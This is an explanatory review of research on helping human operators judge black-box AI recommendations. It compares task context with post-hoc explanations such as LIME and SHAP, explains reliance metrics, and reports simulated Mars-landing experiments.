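# Task context and post-hoc explanations as ways to support human operators of black-box recommender systems

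## The operator's decision and two ways to inform it

In many workplaces, an AI system recommends a course of action and a person decides whether to follow it. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2022) gives mission planning in aviation, loan eligibility and medical diagnosis as examples. The person is a safeguard only if they can tell good recommendations from bad ones, which is hard when they cannot inspect the system's reasoning. Information about the situation itself might help, as might an explanation of the system's recommendation.

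Suppose the operator commands a spacecraft orbiting Mars and has to land a probe. The onboard computer has planned a trajectory, which the commander can execute or abort. The computer recommends aborting. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, put online volunteers in this position with a simulated computer and showed different groups different information.

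With no support, the commander sees six charts of the planned trajectory: velocity against altitude; heating rate, heat load and acceleration, each over time; the path in latitude and longitude; and landing confidence. Shading marks the safe, risky and dangerous ranges. The commander enters a decision, sees the computer's recommendation to abort, and then makes a final decision. The screen doesn't show the reason for the recommendation or the conditions at Mars.

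With task context, the commander sees three more screens before the charts. They show the positions of the navigation satellites, the dust storms, and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. In Srivastava and Feigh's 2022 slides, coverage by two satellites is bad, three is okay and five is great, while the weather is rated from no risk to high risk. The commander judges whether conditions are safe enough for a landing before looking at the trajectory.

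A commander given only the explanation sees one sentence with the "abort" advice and no screens on conditions. In the published example, the sentence describes the heating as risky and the acceleration and landing charts as particularly bad. A commander given both kinds of support goes through the three screens and the six charts, then reads the sentence alongside the advice.

The unsupported commander already has a lot of information, including the charts that everyone sees. The sentence refers to two or three of those charts, so it mostly adds the computer's emphasis. The three screens add facts about the environment that the charts reflect at most indirectly.

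### Context, explanations and track records

A recommender here is an AI system that proposes a course of action to an operator, the person who makes the final decision and is responsible for it. The word more often means software that suggests films or products. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, count a recommender as a black box if the operator cannot see its internal workings or cannot interpret them, so the term covers a simple rule that a vendor keeps secret as well as a deep neural network.

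Task context is information about the decision environment, such as the weather or a patient's history, that doesn't depend on how the recommender works. A post-hoc explanation, produced after the recommendation, describes why the system made it. An explanation is local if it covers one recommendation, like the sentence about heating, and global if it covers the system's general behaviour, like a full list of the rules that turn its inputs into outputs. For complex systems, software often has to approximate the reasons, for instance by fitting a simpler model around the case in question.

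It matters whether the recommender has the context too. In the Mars task, the computer planned the trajectory from the same satellite, weather and angle data that the commander saw. With shared task context like this, if the commander and the computer disagree about whether to land, one of them is wrong. But if the commander has also heard that the probe's parachute failed a bench test, and nobody entered this in the computer, a disagreement may mean only that the commander has more information. If an experiment gives people private context of this kind and their decisions improve, the gain may come from the extra facts rather than from better checking of recommendations. Wilson et al. (2025) call this dimension "informational overlap", one of eight they use to describe combinations of human and machine decision-making.

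The recommender's past accuracy is a separate kind of information. A commander who learns that the computer was right in 60% of earlier landings learns nothing about today's weather or the reasons for today's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that knowing a system's accuracy on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training, can correct an operator's beliefs about how often the system is right. However, an operator can't tell from an overall percentage which recommendations are wrong.

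### Trust and reliance

Researchers often ask operators how much they trust a recommender, which is different from measuring what operators do with its advice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They argue that trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand the automation, as is usually the case with a black box.

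Reliance is behaviour, so an experimenter can measure it by recording whether the operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. Measuring trust requires a questionnaire. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) warn in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI) that each method is poorly suited to measuring the other quantity, so a study can end up measuring something it did not set out to measure. Researchers also define trust in different ways. *Trust Us*, an analysis of the two papers most often cited for a definition of trust, contrasts Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude with a rival definition of trust as an intention. It connects the two by proposing that a person weighs the attitude against perceived risk.

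Operators' trust in a system can easily differ from their reliance on it. An operator short of time may accept advice from a system they distrust, and another may trust the system but overrule it because they are more confident in their own judgment. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A rise in reported trust is therefore weak evidence that a form of support works, and may be a bad sign if the recommender is often wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluations measure objective performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

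### Agreement is not performance

Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Calibrated reliance means avoiding both errors. Joint performance is the share of final decisions made with the recommender's advice that are correct.

Some simple accounting ties these together. Let *p* be the probability that the recommender is right. Let *a* be the rate at which the operator agrees with it when it is right, and *b* the rate at which the operator agrees with it when it is wrong. The overreliance rate is then *b* and the underreliance rate is 1 − *a*. In a task with two options, such as execute and abort, an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation necessarily decides correctly. So:

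agreement = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

joint performance = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

(With three or more options the second formula gives only a ceiling, since an operator can reject one wrong answer and choose another.)

Take *p* = 0.6, the accuracy of the computer in the 2024 Mars experiment. Four imaginary operators show how little agreement reveals on its own:

| Operator | *a* | *b* | Agreement | Joint performance |
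|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 100% | 60% |
| Cannot tell right advice from wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 52% |
| Always tells right advice from wrong | 1 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Accepts all wrong advice and a third of right advice | 1/3 | 1 | 60% | 20% |

Three of them agree with the recommender 60% of the time, and their joint performance ranges from 20% to 100%. The operator with *a* = *b* = 0.6 has matched their agreement to the recommender's accuracy and would have done better to accept everything. In general, if *p* is above one half, an operator who cannot tell right advice from wrong does best by always accepting it, and then scores exactly *p*, which is the best that knowing the accuracy alone allows.

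In the Mars studies, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) call 60% agreement with a 60%-accurate recommender "ideal", and Srivastava and colleagues had used the same standard. A perfect operator would agree 60% of the time, but so would someone tossing a suitably weighted coin. An operator whose agreement rate differs from 60% can also perform much better than the coin-tosser. For example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, agreement is 70% and joint performance is 90%. Both papers also report agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations, and those are the figures that are informative about calibration.

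Earlier work has shown that a recommender's accuracy and the operator's rate of agreement with it do not determine the accuracy of the final decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example where accuracy and agreement are both 66.7% and final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general result. For a recommender that is 70% accurate and an operator who agrees with it 70% of the time, their range is 40% to 100%, and an operator who cannot tell right advice from wrong should expect 58%.

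They also show why measuring joint performance is not enough. In a hypothetical case with the same recommender, people start out accepting half of its advice at random and get 50% of decisions right. One form of support cuts agreement to 30% and another raises it to 90%, but both lift joint performance to 60%. With the first, people reject every wrong recommendation, along with many right ones. With the second, they accept every wrong recommendation, and the only ones they reject are right. Joint performance alone would not reveal this difference.

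Adding an operator raises performance above *p* only if the operator's correct rejections outnumber the mistaken ones, that is, if (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) is greater than *p*(1 − *a*). This condition becomes harder to meet as the recommender improves. An operator with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5 raises accuracy from 60% to 74% with a weaker recommender, but lowers it from 95% to 88% with a stronger one. Whether a study finds that some support made people "better than the AI" therefore depends heavily on how good the AI was.

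By the same arithmetic, an operator can seem to rely on the recommender both too little and too much. If *p* = 0.9, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.8, joint performance is 87.5%. Accepting everything would give 90%, so this looks like underreliance. Yet 8 of the 12.5 points of error come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like overreliance. Guo and colleagues found this contradiction in published experiments and propose a different definition of reliance to remove it. For cases where the person and the AI disagree, they compare how often the person sides with the AI with how often an ideally rational decision-maker would. Reliance loss is the performance lost by siding with the AI too often or too rarely. The remaining loss, which they call discrimination loss, comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. Both support methods are mainly meant to reduce discrimination loss, though either could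 also change how often the operator agrees with the AI overall.

Many studies do not print *a* and *b*. If a two-option study gives *p*, agreement and joint performance, a reader can recover them:

*a* = (agreement + joint performance − (1 − *p*)) / 2*p*

*b* = ½ + (agreement − joint performance) / 2(1 − *p*)

For example, if *p* = 0.6, agreement is 70% and joint performance is 80%, the operator accepted about 92% of correct recommendations and 37.5% of wrong ones.

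### How studies measure reliance

The rates *a* and *b* count every agreement, including cases in which the operator would have made the same choice without advice. Many researchers therefore record one decision before the advice appears and another after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first decision already matches the advice. When the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes: the person wrongly follows the advice, rightly follows it, wrongly keeps the first decision or rightly keeps it.

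*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for two ratios that summarise these outcomes. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice, out of those where their first decision was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person keeps their first decision, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. The switch fraction is the share of all initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice, regardless of which was correct. When the answer is a number rather than a choice, researchers use "weight of advice", the degree to which people shift their estimate towards the AI's (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025).

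The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a commander makes 100 landing decisions with a recommender that is right in 60 of them. In those 60, the commander's first decision is right 50 times and wrong 10 times, and the commander switches to the advice in 7 of the 10. In the other 40, the first decision is right 30 times and wrong 10 times, and the commander abandons 6 of the 30 right decisions. The commander never changes a decision that agrees with the advice.

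| Measure | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 73 of 100 decisions | 73% |
| Joint performance | 81 of 100 decisions | 81% |
| Switch fraction | 13 of 40 initial disagreements | 32.5% |
| Overreliance, among all wrong recommendations (*b*) | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Overreliance, where the first decision was right (1 − RSR) | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Underreliance, among all right recommendations (1 − *a*) | 3 of 60 | 5% |
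| Underreliance, where the first decision was wrong (1 − RAIR) | 3 of 10 | 30% |

This commander's main problem is overreliance according to *a* and *b* (40%, against 5% underreliance), but underreliance according to the relative measures (30%, against 20% overreliance). Both calculations are correct. They differ because the relative measures leave out the 50 easy cases in which commander and recommender were both right and the 10 cases in which both were wrong from the start, while *a* and *b* include all 60 and count those 10 as overreliance.

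Published experiments use both schemes in about equal numbers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, started from 729 search results and kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten follow what they call the traditional view, which is based on whether the final decision accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Ten use the relative measures, which date from 2023. Two take a "dominance" view, which is based on the technology's influence over its user. The same behaviour can therefore get conflicting labels. If someone starts out wrong, receives right advice and adopts it, this is appropriate reliance under the traditional view and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

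The choice of individual metrics varies just as much. Accuracy appears in 16 of the 22 studies, overreliance in 13, RAIR in 10, RSR in nine and underreliance in eight. The review's own definition of overreliance is not quite consistent. Its text defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, while the formula in its appendix counts only correct first decisions that became wrong and divides them by all initial disagreements. That formula would give a third figure for the imaginary commander, 15%. Raees and Papangelis also left out studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so practice in the wider literature is probably looser. Twenty of their 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI, which limits how far any of these numbers apply to professional operators.

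Twenty of the studies collected a decision both before and after the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues have reservations about that design, because many real operators see the recommendation immediately and because people may stick to their first answer. The design also complicates comparing context with explanations. In the Mars task, operators receive context before their first decision and the explanation after it. RAIR and RSR are measured from the first decision, so they do not count any improvement that context makes to it. The rates *a* and *b* do, because they depend only on the operator's final decision.

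## Theory: what context and explanations can each tell an operator

To accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones, an operator must see some difference between them. A recommendation that says only "abort" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Task context and post-hoc explanations can each provide such a difference.

### How software explains a recommendation

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining the output of any trained model. Both give each input a number that shows how much it raised or lowered the output.

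Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It needs no access to a recommender's workings, only the ability to run it on new inputs. Suppose the Mars computer puts the risk of a failed landing at 90% when there is a dust storm near the site and the entry angle is steep. LIME then proceeds as follows:

1. It describes the case by features that a person can recognise, each either present or absent, such as "storm near the site".
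2. It creates many variants of the case by switching off randomly chosen features.
3. It runs the recommender on every variant and records the risk.
4. It weights each variant by its similarity to the real case.
5. It fits a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. The coefficients of that model are the explanation.

In symbols, let *f* be the recommender, *g* the linear model, *z* a variant, *z′* its list of present and absent features, and π(*z*) its similarity to the real case. LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

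Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*)]²

with a cap on the number of features. In the paper's medical illustration, a doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" count towards a prediction of flu and that "no fatigue" counts against it.

The linear model is only meant to hold near the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the recommender is strongly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation. An explanation can also fail because it uses the wrong features. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of image patches will explain why, because the tint covers the whole image.

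SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the team. What they divide is the gap between the output for this case and the "base value", which is the output to expect with no inputs known. Suppose the Mars computer would estimate these risks:

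| Inputs known | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| Storm only | 50% |
| Entry angle only | 40% |
| Both | 90% |

If the storm comes first, it adds 20 points and the angle then adds 40. If the angle comes first, it adds 10 and the storm then adds 50. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, so the storm gets (20 + 50)/2 = 35 points and the angle gets (40 + 10)/2 = 25. Together they account for the 60 points between the base value and the output. With *M* inputs, the share of input *i* is

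φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where *v*(*S*) is the expected output with only the inputs in *S* known, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers sum to the output, missing inputs get zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME with its usual settings lacks at least one of these properties, but a particular choice of weights makes its regression produce Shapley values.

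This uniqueness doesn't guarantee that operators get the information they need. In the example, the storm alone adds 20 points and the angle alone adds 10. The remaining 30 appear only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits them equally. A commander who sees "storm 35, angle 25" cannot tell that the combination is the main danger.

Many systems offer a written rationale instead of numbers. Software can fill in a template with the largest SHAP values, or a language model can write the text. A language model writes a rationale as it writes any text, by continuing what came before, which may include the recommendation itself. This procedure does not ensure that the text reflects the computation behind the recommendation, so a fluent rationale can cite a factor that did not affect the recommendation and omit one that did. It can also skip the step that the operator needs to check.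 In its review of earlier research, *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes an AI system whose explanations did not show how or why the cited sources supported its prediction.

### Assumptions, cost and instability

Anyone who calculates SHAP values has to decide what "not knowing" an input means. They can fill the gap with values drawn from all other cases, or only from cases that resemble the one being explained in the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two methods give the same SHAP values only if the inputs are independent.

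The two options can give very different results. Suppose steep angles have always coincided with storms, and the computer uses only the storm reading. The first option gives the storm all 60 points, while the second gives 30 each to the storm and the angle, because knowing the angle is as good as knowing the storm. Both are proper Shapley values, but a commander who sees 30 points for the angle may wrongly conclude that the computer uses it. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second option, then approximate it with the first by assuming that the features are independent.

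Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. So when two methods disagree, there may be no fact about the recommender that settles which is right.

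Computing time is a weaker objection to SHAP than Srivastava and Feigh suggest. They consider LIME and SHAP unsuited to urgent, high-stakes decisions, partly because SHAP needs exponential computing time. That applies to exact calculation, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes as NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. In practice, people use approximations or a version designed for decision trees. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, needed about 2.5 seconds per SHAP explanation for a model with twelve inputs. That may be too slow for a driver, but a commander planning a landing could wait that long.

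Srivastava and Feigh also object that small changes in the input can change the explanation a lot, and recent work mostly supports them. Patel trained a model to predict income from census data, froze it, and then rounded people's ages into three, five or ten bands before the model received them. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people tested. For 45% to 94% of the 120, depending on the banding, the class stayed the same but SHAP's value for age changed by a larger amount than in 95% of comparisons between repeated runs on unchanged data. When rerun on unchanged data, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. LIME is usually checked by how well its linear model fits, but the fit hardly changed when the explanations did.

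There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Sorting people into three bands shifted their ages by more than six years on average, so part of the change in SHAP was a correct response to a different input. The ranking of inputs also barely changed, so a screen listing the three most important factors would have stayed much the same. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) reports worse results. On banking and credit data, LIME and SHAP both scored on average below 0.50, which the paper treats as a sign of high instability, and well below DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks.

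### Why context might help

The main argument for task context is that it lets operators assess the situation themselves before the recommender's advice arrives. Srivastava and colleagues base this argument on the "OODA loop", a model of decision making in four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Observing means collecting data, and orienting means turning the data into a picture of the situation. A recommender does both and also proposes the decision, so the operator has to judge a proposal without having judged the situation, and has little basis for rejecting a wrong one. Better explanation software would not solve this problem, because an explanation comes after the advice and the operator must work backwards from it to the situation.

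Srivastava and Feigh also argue that context is practical to provide, because the recommender already uses it as input and a designer can display it without approximating the algorithm or revealing how it works. This is convincing for the Mars task, where the relevant context fits on three screens. But a credit model may have hundreds of inputs, and someone would have to choose which to show. To choose well, they would need to know which inputs matter, which is what LIME and SHAP are meant to estimate.

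The psychology behind the argument comes partly from naturalistic decision making, the study of how people make difficult decisions in real settings. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes this field's view that experts start from a hunch and then test it. It cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. This favours giving operators the means to form their own view before they see the advice. Whether it favours context over explanations is less clear, since either could supply evidence against that view.

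A second strand of theory concerns situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives the standard definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a commander perceives a dust storm, understands that it threatens the landing site, and expects it to be there when the probe arrives. According to the National Academies, a recent meta-analysis found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This relationship need not be causal, since skilled operators may both read the situation better and act better. The National Academies also include the AI's performance, status and information among the things an operator must be aware of, so the theory gives a reason to offer explanations too.

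Research on shared mental models also suggests both a use for task context and a limit to it. A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works. In human teams, people with similar models of the task and of each other can anticipate what their teammates will need and do. Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, found that shared models made human-agent teams faster and more accurate. Teams improved when the person and the software each had a model of the other, but the effects were both good and bad when only one did. Task context can align their models of the task, but it doesn't show the commander how the computer weighs a storm against a good entry angle, which is part of the commander's model of the computer.

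Research on human judgment separates these two kinds of knowledge more sharply. In a typical experiment, people learn to predict an outcome from several cues and receive different kinds of feedback. "Task information" describes how the cues relate to the outcome, while "cognitive information" describes how much weight the person gives each cue. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed this research in 1989 and concluded that task information was what improved performance.

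This supports context over explanations only by a loose analogy. Task information is knowledge of how cues relate to outcomes, while a weather screen shows only the current value of one cue. The policy in those experiments was also the learner's own, whereas an explanation describes the policy of the recommender, whose mistakes the operator is supposed to catch.

### What the information is worth

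Decision theory defines the value of a piece of information as the best expected result a decision-maker can achieve with it, minus the best they can achieve without it. This calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each signal occurs with each outcome. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that real people may get less from a signal, because they misinterpret it or give it too much or too little weight.

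Suppose the Mars computer advises on ten landings and is right about six. It fails in all four landings with a dust storm near the site and never fails otherwise. Compare three operators who cannot judge the landings any other way and who know that the computer is right more often than not:

| Operator | Best policy | Correct decisions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the advice | Accept everything | 6 |
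| Sees the weather but does not know its significance | Accept everything | 6 |
| Sees the weather and knows that the computer fails in storms | Accept in clear weather, reject in storms | 10 |

The weather screen alone does not help the second operator, and may even hurt if the operator guesses what the weather means. Accepting the advice in clear weather and rejecting it in storms would give ten correct decisions, while the reverse would give none. An operator who chose between these two policies by tossing a coin would average five, which is worse than accepting all the advice.

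An operator who knows that the computer fails in storms, but can't find out whether there is one, also does best by always accepting its recommendations. Operators make four extra correct decisions when they have both pieces of information, and none when they have only one. In the second Mars experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, the researchers did not disclose the one condition under which the computer failed. Participants with context therefore started roughly in the second operator's position, apart from what training and common sense told them about storms, and had to work out the rest.

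Explanations have a definite place in this scheme. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the inputs and the recommendation gains nothing from an explanation. If *R* is the best achievable expected result, *X* the inputs, *Ŷ* the recommendation and *Z* the explanation, then

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

The proof treats the explanation as something calculated from the inputs and the recommendation, so it adds no information about the true state of the world for anyone who already has both. By a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, the explanation therefore can't improve the expected result. This also holds for methods that use random sampling, such as LIME, because noise unrelated to the world carries no information about it.

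Guo and colleagues also derive a corollary that weakens the argument for context over explanations. An ideal operator who sees everything the model takes as input gains nothing from the recommendation either. People use recommenders because they can't extract everything from the inputs themselves, and an explanation might help them for the same reason.

Guo and colleagues describe how this could work for people with different limitations. Some people take in only an imprecise version of the inputs because processing them fully takes too much effort, and they may find a few highlighted factors easier to use than the whole case. Others understand the situation but choose imperfectly. They can compare the highlighted factors with their own understanding to estimate whether the advice is right. People who know nothing about how the inputs or the advice relate to the outcome gain nothing from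 an explanation unless it directly gives something like the probability that the advice is correct. The second operator in the table is close to this last group.

They also estimate how much information explanations contain. In an example based on chest X-rays, a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. Ideal use of the patient data improves the expected result by roughly 25% over a decision based on the overall frequency of disease. LIME and SHAP explanations, used ideally but without the patient data, improve it much less, and less than a similar past case does. For spotting fake hotel reviews, LIME's highlighted words or a pair of similar reviews provide about 40% to 50% of the attainable gain, so a large part of the information an operator could use is still in the case itself.

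An explanation is more useful if it covers what the operator would otherwise miss. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests drawing attention to signals that the AI uses and people do not. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a variant of SHAP that shows which inputs contribute information that human decisions miss. In its experiment, showing people this variant alongside ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more than showing ordinary SHAP alone. The effect of highlighting also depends on how people interpret what they see, which designers need to model, according to *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026).

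### What explanations can show and context cannot

A system can reason badly from good data, and an operator who sees only the data can't directly see the reasoning. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by training an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow or the background.

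The students had the full task context from the start because they could see the photographs. Fewer than half thought of the snow, and those who did also had other guesses. The study was small, had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and used a classifier with a deliberately obvious flaw. Still, it shows that explanations can reveal a flaw that no amount of information about the animals would have revealed directly. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset where the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A list of the most important inputs would reveal that a model relied on the number, but a doctor studying the patient would have no reason to suspect it.

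Discovering that a system relies on a bad reason is more useful for deciding whether to deploy it than for deciding whether to accept a single recommendation. The husky classifier relied on the background in its eight correct predictions as well as its two mistakes. An operator who rejected every prediction based on snow or its absence would have rejected all ten, so they would have to look at the animals to find the two mistakes.

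In the Mars example, by contrast, an explanation could supply what the second operator lacks. Suppose the SHAP values over several landings show that the computer gives storms almost no weight. A commander who knows that storms endanger probes can infer where the computer is likely to fail. The explanation thus helps the commander find the error boundary, but the context, here the weather screen, is needed to tell which side of it today's landing is on, so neither can replace the other.

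Explanations can also reveal inputs. If the commander has no wind data and the explanation lists high winds as the main reason to abort, the commander learns that winds are high. Guo and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the operator already has the inputs, so even an ideal operator could benefit from the explanation. The explanation then provides the same kind of information as context, but only for the one or two inputs it mentions.

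Context also has practical limits. The National Academies warn about high volumes of information in military operations and call for displays tailored to each role to reduce overload. A doctor with two minutes may have time to read three highlighted findings but not a ten-year history. Context can also arrive too late or go out of date, as when a satellite's last image of a storm is several hours old. An explanation that software calculates from the recommender's data is quicker to read, but it is no more current than that data.

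### Evidence for and against each option

Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which a system helps the operator narrow down the options and then gives evidence for and against whichever ones the operator wants to consider. The system does not need to recommend anything. He compares an adviser called Bluster, who announces an answer and defends it, with one called Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and points out its strengths and weaknesses. Ordinary explanations are like Bluster's advice, because they justify the machine's choice and contain little that would support a different one.

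Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as plausible, without recommending one of them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the lesion's colour, its location on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it. The asymmetric shape, itchiness and a recent change of colour count against it. As with task context, the doctor examines the patient's condition rather than the tool's reasoning. But the tool still selects and interprets the evidence, and Miller expects existing explanation methods to generate some of it, so the approximations and hidden assumptions of those methods would carry over.

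Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where there is time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. Withholding the system's answer also deprives the person of the most useful information available when the system is much more accurate than they are.

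*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments using "weight of evidence", a measure of how strongly an observation favours a hypothesis over its negation. People who received evidence for and against each hypothesis decided more accurately and relied less on the system than those who received either a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. However, they were slightly more prone to underreliance than the recommendation group.

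In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 participants to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Most had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, but participants who could explore evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

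The groups did differ in how much evidence they required before accepting a theme. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *H* is the share of real themes that people accepted, *F* is the share of false ones they accepted, and *z* converts a share into a score on the normal distribution. A lower *c* means that people accept on weaker evidence. Recommendations lowered it by about 0.2, and recommendations with explanations by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation left it close to the level of people who had no AI.

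Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". Whether it is harmful depends on the task. The baseline in their statistical model was strongly cautious (1.16, where zero is neutral), so recommendations may have moved people towards a more balanced threshold. A shift in the same direction would be dangerous in their motivating example, where a forensic analyst who accepts matches too readily may accuse innocent people. It could be an improvement in a screening task where missed cases are worse than false alarms.

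The most recent work partly returns to recommendations. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) proposes that the system rank the hypotheses by the arguments for and against each. Users can dispute an argument's weight or add their own arguments and hypotheses. The paper presents the ranking as the system's preferences rather than a decision, but an operator in a hurry can treat the top hypothesis as a recommendation. Miller had already warned that showing probabilities for the options could make people fixate on the most likely one.

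## Experiments on task context alone: simulated Mars landings

Srivastava and colleagues tested the argument for task context at the Georgia Institute of Technology in two experiments, called phases. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, funded the work. In phase 1 the computer advising the Mars commander was always right, and in phase 2 it was right 60% of the time. Neither phase included explanations, so the experiments compared operators who had context with operators who had only the charts and the advice.

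### The task

A participant with context went through each landing in six steps:

1. They looked at the three screens on satellites, dust storms and entry angle.
2. They judged whether conditions were risky or safe enough for a landing, and the computer then revealed its own judgment.
3. They saw the six charts of the planned trajectory, which the researchers call "figures of merit".
4. They made an initial decision to execute or abort.
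5. They saw the computer's recommendation.
6. They made a final decision.

People without context started at step 3. Nobody had a time limit.

Each phase had 90 participants in six groups. A third saw no screens, a third only viewed them, and a third also answered a question about each one, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Within each third, half only looked at the charts and half had to mark every chart "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". The researchers added the questions and the marking to make people process the information rather than click past it.

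The participants were adults in the United States, recruited online, and the researchers assumed no relevant experience. Each watched a training video made for their group and did six practice landings with feedback. Those who passed went on to ten test landings, where they were not told whether their decisions were correct. In 2024 Srivastava and Feigh gave the pass mark as five correct practice decisions out of six. In their 2022 slides on phase 1, the standard was instead two correct decisions in the last three practice landings and correct answers to five-sixths of the questions about conditions.

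This filter could bias the results because people took the practice test after joining a group. If the screens made practice easier, weaker participants would have passed more often in the context groups, and the results would understate the benefit of context. A passing standard that included extra questions for some groups would have the opposite effect.

The researchers generated scenarios from a physics simulation, picked a suitable mix, and fixed the computer's answers in advance instead of using a working AI. This let them control exactly when the computer was wrong. They also made its judgment of the conditions at step 2 correct in every scenario of both phases, including those where its recommendation at step 5 was wrong. So the context groups received more than context, because along with three screens of facts they had a compulsory pause to assess the risk and a second opinion on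 the conditions that was always correct.

### Phase 1: a computer that was always right

Before seeing the recommendation, people without context made the same decision as the computer in 60% to 85% of landings, and people with context did so in 80% to 95%. The difference was statistically significant (F(2,82) = 10.4, p = 0.0001). Since the computer was always right, these figures are also the accuracy of people's own decisions, so novices judged landings better when they could see the conditions.

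After the recommendation, the difference disappeared, and final agreement averaged about 90% whether or not people had context (F = 0.08, p = 0.93). In the discussion of their 2022 paper on phase 1, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh write that context improved team performance, but in the conclusion they write that final team performance did not improve significantly. The test supports the statement in the conclusion. They also note that results varied less between participants with context, which could matter where one bad operator can do great damage, but they tested only for differences in averages, not in spread.

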